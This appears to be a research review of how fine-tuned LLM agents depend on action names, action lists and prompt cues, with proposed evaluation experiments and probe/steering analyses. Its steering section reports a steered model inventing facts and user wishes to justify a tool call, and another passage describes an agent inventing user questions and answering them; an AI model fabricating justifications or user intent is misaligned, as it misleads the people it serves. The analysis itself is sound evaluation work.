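Training also made this model worse at the task when the actions had symbols for names. Its success rate fell from 27% to 13%, or from 54 to 26 of the 200 test tasks. Random variation between episodes is unlikely to explain this drop, but each model comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different result. After training, both Qwen3 models also did worse with either set of new names. The first column alone would suggest that all four models had improved.

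In other environments, the models kept more of their improvement. In ScienceWorld, the four models kept between 16% and 54% of their gains when the names changed. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, they kept at least two-thirds, and usually about 90%. Qwen3-14B's score, for instance, rose from 9.6 to 88.9 with the original names and from 9.4 to 84.0 with synonyms.

So when actions are renamed in WebShop, fine-tuned agents' performance can collapse or barely change. The AgentGym models were trained on far more recorded WebShop runs (3,930, compared with 351 for AgentBench). They are also newer and were tested with different synonyms, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains why their performance changed less.

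In some cases, the control shows that fine-tuning didn't increase the drop. After fine-tuning, Gemma3-4B scored 10.8 points lower in WebShop with symbols than with the original names, but it had already scored 12.3 points lower before fine-tuning. With synonyms, fine-tuning increased the drop from 16.8 points to 35.2.

A drop in percentage points can mislead when the untrained model is very weak. Gemma3-4B solved only 7.5% of ALFWorld tasks before training, so it had at most 7.5 points to lose. The share of its original score that a model keeps is a useful second measure. When synonyms replaced the action names, the untrained model kept 93% of its score and the trained model kept 34%.

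Some environments also have too few test tasks for the comparison to be informative. Movie and Weather have 20 each, and Maze and Wordle have 25, so each task is worth 4 or 5 points. The paper lists 50 tasks for AgentBench's ALFWorld, but the scores include 45% and 55%, which are impossible with 50 tasks that either succeed or fail. All the scores are multiples of 5, so there may have been only 20 tasks.

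### Reinforcement learning may add less reliance on names

PIPE's trained agents all learned by imitating recorded runs. Tajdini and colleagues made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 2,501 single-turn tasks from BFCL. They replaced the names of functions and their arguments with neutral ones such as "function_01". Renaming lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 2.2 points before training (63.7% to 61.5%) and 2.6 points after it (73.3% to 70.7%). Qwen3.5-4B lost 2.2 points before training and 0.2 after. By this measure, training added almost no reliance on names.

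Names still mattered when the model had to choose between two versions of a tool. In another test, the researchers added a cheaper or faster version of the right tool under a new name and requested the cheaper or faster option. The trained Qwen2.5-3B made the right call in 29.3% of cases with the familiar names and 46.0% when all the names were neutral. For the untrained model, the figures were 24.2% and 41.9%. Familiar names therefore lowered accuracy about equally in both models, so the effect must have come from earlier training.

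These results come from only one training run per model, on tasks that end after one turn. In a long episode, a slightly higher chance of writing the wrong name could do much more damage.

### Agents keep using commands that no longer exist

Gu and colleagues print some episodes in which the trained agents fail. In one, the agent is shopping for a men's dress shirt, and the prompt lists "find" and "press" as the valid actions. The agent tries to click on an option anyway. After receiving an error message that "click" is invalid and that it should use "press" instead, it tries to click on a size. In an ALFWorld episode, an agent has to use "navigate to" but keeps writing "go to", even after the same kind of correction.

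When synonyms replaced the action names in AgentGym's ScienceWorld environment, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B mistakenly used the old names 13.2 times per task, compared with 0.15 times without fine-tuning. In ALFWorld, another AgentGym environment, the figures were 5.5 and 0.01.

The agents' use of old action names doesn't explain the whole drop in success. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B used old names only about 0.3 times per ALFWorld task, yet its success rate fell from 55% to 44% with synonyms and 36% with symbols. Gemma3-12B used old names less often with symbols than with synonyms (1.2 times per task compared with 1.8), but its success rate was much lower with symbols. These agents must also have made other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong new command.

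The other mistakes can be very different, as a printed example from AgentBench's database environment shows. The agent was asked how many medals the United States had won. It correctly used the new name for the answer action, but it never queried the database. It answered with the column heading "Total", then invented further questions from the user and answered those too.

Untrained models can also keep using an old name if they know it from elsewhere. In an environment where agents write database queries, the action name is the standard marker that opens a block of SQL code. After the researchers replaced this marker with a synonym, untrained Gemma3-4B still used the old one 6.9 times per task, compared with 0.4 times for the fine-tuned version.

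### Measure which name the agent prefers

PIPE's other measure, *Interface Reliance* (IR), gives the agent a choice. The prompt lists every action under both its original name and a synonym, and either one works. For each task *k*, the evaluator counts how often the agent uses original names (n_old,k) and synonyms (n_new,k). Over *K* tasks,

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[(n_old,k + α) / (n_new,k + α)] )

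The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means the agent has no overall preference, and a higher value means it prefers the original names.

Say an agent uses a synonym once in a short task and original names 20 times in a long one. The ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, and almost all of it comes from the long task. IR instead takes the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2, which reduces the long task's influence. This makes sense because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so 20 uses in one task are closer to one decision than to 20 separate ones.

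(The paper also reports ordinary averages, to show that they are unreliable, but something has gone wrong with them. An ordinary average can't be smaller than the geometric mean of the same positive numbers, yet for the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B in ScienceWorld the two are 0.25 and 7.69. The ratios behind the ordinary averages may be upside down.)

An agent might prefer whichever name comes first in the prompt, so Gu and colleagues ran every test twice, once in each order. The paper describes two ways of combining the runs, and they can give different results. Suppose an agent uses only the original name, 19 times, when that name comes first, and only the synonym, 4 times, when the order is reversed. Averaging the counts gives 9.5 and 2, and an IR of 10.5/3 = 3.5. Computing the two ratios separately and taking their geometric mean gives √(20 × 0.2) = 2. Anyone reporting IR should therefore state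 which method they used.

In ScienceWorld, the four models had IRs between 0.22 and 0.88 before fine-tuning, so they slightly or strongly preferred the synonyms. Afterwards, their IRs were between 2.65 and 7.69. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, their IRs went from about 1 to between 1.13 and 4.37. Here too, comparing a model's IR with its value before fine-tuning is more informative than the final value, because models don't always start at 1.

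The highest IR in the paper, 15.5 for AgentLM-13B in AgentBench's ALFWorld, is about the output format. According to their list of replacements, Gu and colleagues renamed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which introduce the agent's reasoning and its command. Household commands such as "heat" kept their names, yet the paper describes the result as near-exclusive use of the original action names. The value also depends heavily on α, falling from 29.8 when α is 0.5 to 8.3 when α is 2.

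An IR near 1 can also occur despite a severe problem. AgentLM-13B and AgentLM-70B had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93 in AgentBench's WebShop, where renaming reduced their scores almost to zero. They may have used both names about equally when they had the choice, but an agent that makes no valid calls also gets an IR of 1, because the ratio is then (0 + 1)/(0 + 1). Reporting the number of calls alongside IR would distinguish these cases.

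### Reliance on names can rise and then fall

To see how reliance develops, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentLM's training data for eight passes and tested it after each one. In the database environment, the score with the original names rose early in training, while the scores with new names fell and IR rose. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell a little. A developer who stopped training early because the score with the original names was high might have picked one of the versions that handled new names worst.

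Recovery was weaker in an environment where agents operate a Linux computer, and occurred mainly with symbols. The authors take this to mean that the shortcut is harder to overcome when names carry no meaning, but the result suggests the opposite, if anything. In ScienceWorld, the gap between old and new names lasted through all eight passes for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, so more training does not reliably close it.

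### Where renaming does little harm

Renaming the actions hardly affected fine-tuned models in AgentGym's database-query environment, where Δ was between −1.5 and +1.75. In TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, fine-tuned models lost 4 to 8.5 points, about as much as untrained models did. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions do when there are few of them and plenty of training runs, and rely on memorised names when there are many actions. ScienceWorld has 26 action names, TextCraft has 3, and the query environment has 1. A query task also ends after one action, so mistakes can't build up.

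The WebShop results don't fit this explanation well. AgentBench's version of WebShop has two action names and 351 training runs, while TextCraft has three names and 374 runs of about the same length. Yet the AgentLM models' performance collapsed in WebShop, while the performance of the models trained on TextCraft mostly held up. The two groups of models are different, so the number of actions may still matter, but it can't fully explain the results.

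A small drop is also less reassuring when the agent does badly to begin with. In Wordle, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 100% to 32% with the original names. Renaming the actions then lowered it by only 6 points on average, but that doesn't make the agent robust.

Some renaming is too mild to be much of a test, because an agent could pass by recognising the informative part of the name, which hasn't changed. In the Weather environment, "get_snow_forecast" becomes "fetch_snow_forecast". *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite data, likewise changes only the first word of each tool name.

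The February 2026 version of the PIPE paper claims that fine-tuning on recorded runs "inherently induces interface shortcuts". In its ICML abstract, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* says only that this fine-tuning can increase reliance on the training interface, with sharp performance drops in several environments. The results support this narrower claim much better.

### New names can make the task harder

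PIPE is supposed to leave the descriptions intact, but its program also replaces action names when they occur as ordinary words. In the symbol version of the TextCraft prompt, it replaces "get" with "z1" and "inventory" with "z2", so the agent reads that it can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". Even a careful reader would find this harder to follow, regardless of training.

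*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with rules about which words to leave unchanged. It studied models that write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how computer systems behave. The models weren't agents, but the experiment separates two effects that PIPE can mix together. The researchers split 111 tasks into halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half, along with other tasks, so they could measure how random new names affected each copy on tasks it had seen and on tasks it hadn't.

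For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, renaming lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on unseen tasks, where the model could not have memorized the answers during this training. The drop on seen tasks was 3.3 points larger, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.2 to 7.3. For Gemma 4 31B, the drop on unseen tasks was 1.3 points, which could be chance. So unfamiliar names can lower accuracy by themselves, and the size of this effect varies between models.

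An evaluator could run a similar test on agents by training one copy of an agent on runs that use "click" and another on the same runs with "press", then testing both copies with both names. If each copy does better with the name from its own training, the difficulty of the words can't explain the difference.

How a test treats old names also affects how much accuracy drops after renaming. When Bisharat and colleagues required exact names, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 21.3%. When they compared only the specified systems' behavior, it fell from 38.4% to 35.3%. Much of the larger drop came from required names that the task description never mentioned. PIPE tells the agent the new names but rejects every old one, so an agent that clicks on the right shirt with an old action name gets no credit.

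This may help explain why AgentLM-7B scored 2.4 in WebShop with symbols in Gu and colleagues' test, but 75.7 when Tajdini and colleagues gave it neutral names and used a program to translate its commands back. If that program also accepted the old commands, the agent could have kept using them. Or perhaps AgentLM handles names like "function_01" better than "z1". Running PIPE twice, once rejecting old names and once accepting them, would show how often an agent chooses the right action but uses its old name.

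### A drop doesn't mean that the agent wasn't reasoning

In the ALFWorld episode with the outdated command, the agent has to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It reasons that the CD is probably on the desk, then writes "go to desk 1". The destination follows from its reasoning, and only the verb is out of date. Renaming the actions reveals a habit in how this agent writes commands, but little about how it decided where to go.

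To test whether reasoning corrects an agent's habit of using the old names, an evaluator can collect prompt actions and CoT actions under both the old and the new names. Suppose that after the renaming, the agent uses an old name in 40% of its prompt actions and 10% of its CoT actions. Its reasoning is correcting most of these mistakes, even if the remaining ones ruin many episodes. If both figures are 40%, the reasoning isn't helping with the names, though it may still help with the plan.

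An agent that can handle renamed actions may still be taking its actions straight from the prompt, which still contains the goal, the history and the descriptions. It may also fail in a new environment. In a Stanford course project, Liu and Sjoqvist trained an agent with GRPO in BabyAI that handled superficial changes to its prompt but failed in ALFWorld.

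## Test whether a suspected shortcut explains a failure to transfer

An agent can handle new names in a familiar environment but still fail in a new one. A test in a held-out environment measures how much of the gain from training transfers, but it can't explain a loss. An agent trained in the simulated kitchen may fail in the web shop because it relied on a cue that the shop doesn't provide, such as an action list. It may lack a skill that no kitchen task requires, such as narrowing down a search. Or it may pick the right shirt but write the command in a form that the shop rejects. All three lead to the same low score, but only the first is a prompt shortcut.

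A good held-out score is ambiguous too, because the new tasks may contain the same cue. Liu and colleagues keep the action list in their ALFWorld prompt for held-out task types, so that test would not reveal whether an agent depended on the list.

An evaluator who suspects a particular cue therefore has to change only that cue. In the grid world BabyAI, for example, one group blamed the action list for a failure, and two students then tested that claim.

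### A fall in WebShop after training in BabyAI

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each agent in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, BabyAI, TextCraft and SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions using a search engine. The test sets ranged from 90 tasks in BabyAI to 400 in SearchQA, with eight attempts at each task. This table shows how much training changed the scores, in points out of 100.

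| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Most of the gain stays in the environment where the agent trained, but a little usually carries over. For example, training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. In an episode that Xi and colleagues show, the untrained model pastes the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one searches for the key details. This transfer is easy to understand because searching well helps in both environments, even though their prompts look different.

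The 7B model trained in BabyAI is the odd one out. Here are the scores before and after that training.

| Tested in | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.30 → 28.36 | 28.59 → 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 23.66 → 22.63 | 31.19 → 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 14.50 → 16.75 | 33.63 → 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 13.19 → 4.50 | 26.56 → 28.13 |
| BabyAI | 61.83 → 86.55 | 67.00 → 88.79 |

The 7B model's average change across the four unfamiliar environments is negative only because of WebShop. In the other three, its score rose by 1.8 points on average. The fall in WebShop is much too large to come from the choice of test tasks, since the standard error with 200 tasks is at most about 3 points.

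One training run can also go wrong by chance, but Xi and colleagues did other runs in which the agent trained in BabyAI second. When the 7B model trained in TextCraft first, its WebShop score fell from 38.30 to 23.00 during the BabyAI stage. The score fell from 34.31 to 25.68 when ALFWorld came first, but only from 47.07 to 44.36 when SearchQA did. An agent already trained in WebShop lost almost nothing (86.50 to 86.38). So BabyAI training does seem to lower WebShop scores, but the size of the drop depends a lot on what the agent learned beforehand.

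### The action list is one explanation among several

Xi and colleagues blame the action list, which only BabyAI prints at every step. They argue that the agent gradually comes to depend on the list, reasons worse over long tasks, and then can't find valid actions in other environments. The example episode they give with this explanation shows a trained agent succeeding in BabyAI with the list in view, so it doesn't show what went wrong in WebShop.

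Their own results only partly fit the explanation. The 3B model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score nearly doubled. The 7B model did slightly better in ALFWorld and clearly better in TextCraft, neither of which prints a list at each step. If dependence on the list fully explained the failure to transfer, those scores should have fallen as well.

Scores also fell sharply when no list had gone missing. After training in ALFWorld, the 7B model scored 72.91 in BabyAI. Further training in WebShop lowered that to 49.65, a bigger drop than the one to be explained, even though BabyAI still printed its list. Training in SearchQA, which has no list either, lowered the 7B model's ALFWorld score from 26.56 to 16.75.

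Differences between the prompts might explain why performance suffered on WebShop but not on ALFWorld. The tasks come from AgentGym, whose standard WebShop prompt states that the agent will receive a list of available actions every round and must click only on values from that list. If Xi and colleagues kept this wording without printing a list, an agent that had learned to look for one would be badly misled. AgentGym's ALFWorld prints a list with the first observation, which may be enough for an agent to get started. This is a guess, but reading the full prompts would be enough to check it.

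If a missing list were the problem, the BabyAI-trained agent should often write commands that WebShop can't execute. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort failed episodes into eight types, and the increase they point out in WebShop is in a different type, where the agent contradicts itself, forgets results or repeats finished steps. These mistakes made up 4.3% of errors for agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. But the second figure combines four training environments, so it isn't specific to BabyAI.

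BabyAI may also be a poor environment for learning general skills. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Agents transferred better from environments that gave them more information to process at each step and required longer, harder plans. Similarity between the training and test environments mattered less. For example, training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved performance in ScienceWorld more than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's tasks are much more like ScienceWorld's.

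BabyAI's observations are a few sentences long, and its tasks are short. After training on the easier half of the tasks, Xi and colleagues' 3B agent needed only 4.2 turns on average. If this brevity explains the failure to transfer, training on BabyAI would transfer badly with or without a list.

Four environments are very few for judging which of their properties matter, and BabyAI wasn't among them. The two studies also disagree about ALFWorld. Liu, Guan and colleagues rate it the worst of their four for transfer, but Xi and colleagues' agents did better in other environments after training in it. The account rests on more than a correlation, because in a further experiment, adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the observations during training consistently improved transfer. An action list also adds text, so it could conceivably help.

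### Training with and without the list

The Stanford course project directly tested whether the list explained the failure to transfer. The two students trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI for 300 steps of GRPO, once with the list at every step and once with only a few fixed examples of the command format. They kept the tasks and all other settings the same. Then they tested both agents in BabyAI and ALFWorld, with and without a list.

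| | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld without list at each step | ALFWorld with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 | – |
| Trained with list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Trained without list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The two agents did equally well in BabyAI, which makes the comparison fairer. Removing a list from training can keep an agent from learning much. In tic-tac-toe, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports an average return of 0.75 after fine-tuning with the legal moves in the prompt and 0.45 without them. If the same thing had happened in BabyAI, weaker training could have caused a difference in ALFWorld.

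To measure dependence, write S(L, L) for the score of an agent trained and tested with the list, S(L, 0) for the same agent tested without it, and S(0, L) and S(0, 0) for the agent trained without it. The dependence that training with the list adds is

D = [S(L, L) − S(L, 0)] − [S(0, L) − S(0, 0)]

In BabyAI, this gives (0.321 − 0.273) − (0.323 − 0.281) = 0.048 − 0.042 = 0.006. The agent trained with the list lost hardly any more when it was removed than the agent trained without it. The untrained model lost 0.085, more than either. So training with the list doesn't seem to have made the agent depend on it.

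The ALFWorld results support the same conclusion. Giving the agents a list of valid commands didn't help, as it should have if they had failed because the list was missing. The first test listed at most 15 valid commands, chosen at random, which could have left out the right one, but a repeat with the full list gave the same result.

### Why the result isn't decisive

Every score in the ALFWorld test is too close to zero to show a drop. A score of 0.013 means one success in 80 games, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. Testing a 3B model in ALFWorld was sensible, because Xi and colleagues' 3B model had dropped there from 13.19 to 4.50. But a model that solves one game in 80 before training can hardly do worse, so the students couldn't have reproduced that drop or shown that removing the list prevents it.

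The near-zero score without an action list probably has more to do with the prompt and setup than with the model's limits. Che and colleagues tested the untrained 7B version of Qwen2.5 in ALFWorld. It succeeded 11.5% of the time with an action list but only 0.02% without one, when 98% of its steps failed to execute any action. Yet the same model scored 26.56% in Xi and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, which also had no list at each step. An evaluator who starts from a score near zero should fix the prompt before training the model.

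The BabyAI comparison is better, but noisy. The students tested on 50 games. For any score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.32, the standard error can be as high as

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 50) ≈ 0.066

This is the value for games that either succeed or fail. The scores aren't multiples of 0.02, as single-attempt success rates over 50 games would be. They may instead be averages of the training reward, which is higher for faster successes, and the error would then be somewhat smaller. Even the gain from training, about 0.05, is within one standard error. D combines four such scores, so if their errors were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.25 to +0.26. Using the same games for all four would narrow the interval, but a moderate dependence could still go unnoticed.

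Each main result comes from one training run, so chance adds to the uncertainty. In three preliminary runs of 50 steps, the agents without the list ended with the highest reward. In the main experiment, the agent with the list was ahead early, and the agent without it caught up by step 200.

The students' agents also learned much less than the agents they were meant to explain. After training, the students' models scored about 0.32 in BabyAI, roughly half of what Xi and colleagues' 3B model scored before training. Different scoring may account for part of the gap, but the students' models also improved less, by about 5 points compared with 25. If dependence develops gradually, as Xi and colleagues suggest, the students' agents may not have learned enough to show it.

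BabyAI has a command, "check available actions", that returns the list of available actions. Unless the students disabled it, an agent tested without the list could have requested one, which could also have hidden some of the agent's dependence on the list.

The students conclude that the list doesn't explain the failure and that training in BabyAI teaches habits that don't suit ALFWorld. In one episode, their agent has to heat an apple, finds none in the fridge, and tries to use a potato instead. It later tries to cool the potato with "refrigerator 1", which the game calls "fridge 1". This looks like a lack of skill as well as a naming problem. But the untrained model also solved only one game in 80, so we can't tell whether BabyAI taught the agent this behavior.

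This evidence makes the list explanation less likely for the 3B model but doesn't refute it. The drop that prompted the explanation occurred in a 7B model in WebShop, and nobody has tested that model there after training it without the list.

### An experiment that could decide it

The deciding experiment should begin by training the 7B model in BabyAI with the list, using Xi and colleagues' settings, to check that its WebShop score again falls from around 28 to around 10. If it doesn't, there is no drop for the list to explain. The 7B model is convenient here because its WebShop score starts well above the floor.

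Smaller models may need a warm-up before they can score much above zero. Liu, Guan and colleagues gave their model 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its score to 34.4%, and used fine-tuning on expert runs to make ScienceWorld feasible. But they found that such fine-tuning protects performance in the environments it covers during later training. An agent warmed up in WebShop might therefore resist the drop under investigation, as one did when Xi and colleagues trained it in WebShop before BabyAI.

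The evaluator then trains a second group of agents without the list and tests both groups in WebShop, with and without a list. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The figures below are invented, except for the observed drop from 28 to 10.

| Explanation | Trained with list, tested without | Trained with list, tested with | Trained without list, tested without | Trained without list, tested with |
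|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the list | 10 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Lost or missing skills | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar command format | 10 | 28 | 10 | 28 |

The test with a list isn't enough on its own, because a list also shows the agent how to write a command. An agent that recovers when given a list may have needed only the format. Comparing the results with those of agents trained without a list separates the two cases. D is 18 points if the agent depends on the list and zero under the other explanations. Real results will probably reflect a mixture of causes, so the size of D matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

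The untrained model should take both tests too, since it may also need the list. As with renamed actions, it helps to report the drop both in points and as a share of the score. When the list was removed from ALFWorld, one of Che and colleagues' trained models lost 28 points and the untrained model lost 11, but the trained model kept 24% of its score while the untrained model kept almost none. Removing the list also changed which model looked best. With the list, the model trained on true observations scored 7 points higher than the one trained on coin tosses, but without the list it scored 5 points lower.

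WebShop's 200 tasks, with eight attempts each, are enough to detect an 18-point effect, so it makes sense to use extra compute for more training runs. Suppose the final WebShop scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented but plausible figure). With *n* runs per training condition, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is 6 × √(2/n), or 8.5 points with one run each, 4.9 with three and 3.8 with five. Three runs, the number Liu, Guan and colleagues used, would be enough to detect the full effect, but five would be better if the list explains only half of it.

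To make the result easier to interpret, the evaluator should disable "check available actions" and compare agents at checkpoints where they do equally well in BabyAI. Training a third group with irrelevant sentences in place of the list would test whether the amount of text matters. The evaluator should include ALFWorld and TextCraft as targets, because the explanation has to account for the scores that didn't fall, and should also run the test on the 3B model in WebShop, where Xi and colleagues saw a rise.

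The same runs could test the other half of Xi and colleagues' explanation, that dependence on the list weakens the agent's reasoning. An evaluator can collect prompt actions and CoT actions on the same WebShop pages before and after training in BabyAI. If only the CoT actions get worse, the damage is in the reasoning or in how the agent uses it. If both get worse, the agent may have lost a more basic ability. In Liu, Guan and colleagues' experiments, reasoning step by step during training and testing didn't always raise scores in the training environment, but it helped preserve performance in the others. Repeating the BabyAI experiment with agents that never reason would show whether reasoning also helps preserve performance on WebShop.

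## Find when the action is settled

The tests so far compare an agent's actions under different prompts, traces or training. An evaluator can also follow a single response from the end of the prompt to the action and look for the point where the choice is settled. At step 8 of the egg task, the choice to heat the egg might be settled before the model writes any reasoning, or only while it is writing. To look for this point, the evaluator can use the model's internal activations or interrupt the reasoning at intervals and measure the model's confidence in its answer.

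### What a linear probe can show

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model will go on to call a tool. It gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

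P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and *w* is the list of weights. The probe learns the weights from past responses for which the evaluator knows the action the model eventually took.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability of a tool call to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare, because a probe that always predicts the common outcome will usually be right.

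A high probe score before the reasoning starts shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the action. It doesn't show that the model has chosen the action, or even that it uses this information. Suppose that in half the test prompts the goal is a hot egg and the agent is in front of an open microwave, and in the other half the goal is a cool tomato and the agent is in front of an open fridge. A probe that picks up the word "hot" would predict the next command perfectly, even if the model had only read the goal so far.

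A probe needs a text-only baseline, so the evaluator trains a second classifier on the words of the prompt and compares the scores. If the text classifier scores 0.95 and the probe scores 0.96, the probe has found almost nothing beyond what the words already reveal. If the text classifier scores only 0.60, the activations contain much more information, but that information could reflect an understanding of the situation rather than a decision about what to do.

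### Tool calls are predictable before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool. They also report probe results for gpt-oss-20b, but no steering results. The tasks were single requests, not long episodes. Some came from When2Call, an NVIDIA benchmark where the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no tool can help. The others were a mix of simple requests from BFCL and BFCL requests that none of the available tools could serve.

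Just before the first token of reasoning, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe predicted the same decision before the reasoning as at the end more than 80% of the time.

The paper doesn't report a text-only baseline, so we can't tell how much of this could be predicted from the prompt's text alone. The BFCL result is especially hard to interpret because the two kinds of request come from different parts of the benchmark. A probe could do well by detecting that the tool doesn't fit the request, or just by detecting which part of the benchmark the request came from.

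To see whether the activations affect behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed them, a technique called steering. They averaged the activations before reasoning over cases where the model called a tool, did the same for cases where it didn't, and took the difference:

v = mean(h, tool) − mean(h, no tool)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations should make a tool call more likely, and subtracting it should make one less likely. This table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 cases in each direction.

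| Model | When2Call, towards a call | When2Call, away from a call | BFCL, towards a call | BFCL, away from a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 62 | 49 | 53 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | 29 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| GLM-Z1-9B with reasoning | 21 | 11 | 79 | 58 |

(The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%, but the lowest figure at this strength is 11%, and 7% doesn't appear in the table of flip rates.) As a control, the researchers steered the model with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This flipped no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the model.

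The direction is clearly related to tool use, but the experiment can't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning. The researchers steered both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, so a flip could come from a change to the model's state at the end of the prompt or from many small changes during the trace. Steering also flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned than when it didn't. If the trace only justified a decision the model had already made, we would expect the two rates to be closer. But a response with reasoning also has many more tokens to steer, which could explain the difference. Steering only at the last token of the prompt in one run, and only during the trace in another, would separate these possibilities.

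In one example of a flip, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons that the user may want the song and the available function sets the volume, so the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify how steering changed each response. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call, the two judges agreed on the category for 58 of the flipped cases. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

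But an invented reason can still change the action. Once the model has written that setting the volume is correct, it will probably do it. An evaluator could check this by giving the steered trace to the unsteered model, much like the tests with conflicting traces. If the unsteered model also sets the volume, the trace alone is enough to change the action.

### In another task, the decision shows up late

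*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a very different pattern. It uses Qwen3-8B, which can respond with or without reasoning, as an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides when to speak and when to stay silent. Speaking is right at only about 13% of the decision points, so an assistant that always stayed silent would be about 87% accurate but useless.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
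|---|---|
| Only the words of the conversation | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |
| Activations of a separate model, fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, just before its answer | 0.997 |

Before the reasoning, the probe did only slightly better than the words alone, by less than the uncertainty in either score. In the BFCL comparison, many of the silent cases came from ordinary dialogue, while the speaking cases came from specially written scenarios, so a probe could have learned to tell the sources apart. Mendi and Bent therefore trained and tested the probes within one type of scenario at a time. They also chose the layer using only the training data, because picking the best layer on the test data inflates the score.

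The fine-tuned model had to give its decision in the next token, so its activations at that point almost certainly contained it. The 0.997 score is therefore a useful check that the method can find a decision when there is one, but it isn't a surprising finding about the model. The 0.976 score comes from the end of the trace, where the model may already have written down its conclusion. The text baseline was given the conversation but not the trace, so a classifier given the trace might have scored as high.

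The low scores up to three-quarters of the way through are more informative, but they come from only 196 cases with conversations cut to three lines. Full conversations gave a modest signal beyond the text baseline before the reasoning began. A low score also doesn't rule out that the activations represent the decision in a form a linear probe misses.

Mendi and Bent also tested the effect of the reasoning directly. Cutting the trace off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so the first half of the real reasoning kept about 13 percentage points more decisions unchanged. The content therefore had some influence when the probe could barely predict the decision, which suggests that reasoning can start to shape an action well before the probe can reliably predict it.

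Tool calls are readable at once, while speaking is readable only at the end. The models and controls differ, but the difference between the tasks may matter more. A request often makes clear whether any of the tools fits it, while the conversation contains little evidence of whether the assistant will speak. A text-only baseline for When2Call would show how much of the contrast comes from this difference.

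Repeating the probe and its text baseline at several checkpoints would help show what training changes. If training strengthens the direct route, the action should become more readable before the reasoning, by more than the words of the prompt can explain. Mendi and Bent come closest to this experiment. They probed before and after reinforcement learning, and the decision became readable at the same late stage in both cases. But their training didn't improve the assistant's decisions, so we can learn little from the result about agents whose success rates rise.

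### A probe may pick up the next word

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. This is a problem for probes because traces often mention several options. Suppose the egg agent writes that it could go back to countertop 2 or heat the egg. A probe placed just before "countertop 2" might predict that the agent will go there, and a few words later that it will heat the egg. The prediction can change like this even if the agent's choice hasn't changed or hasn't been made yet.

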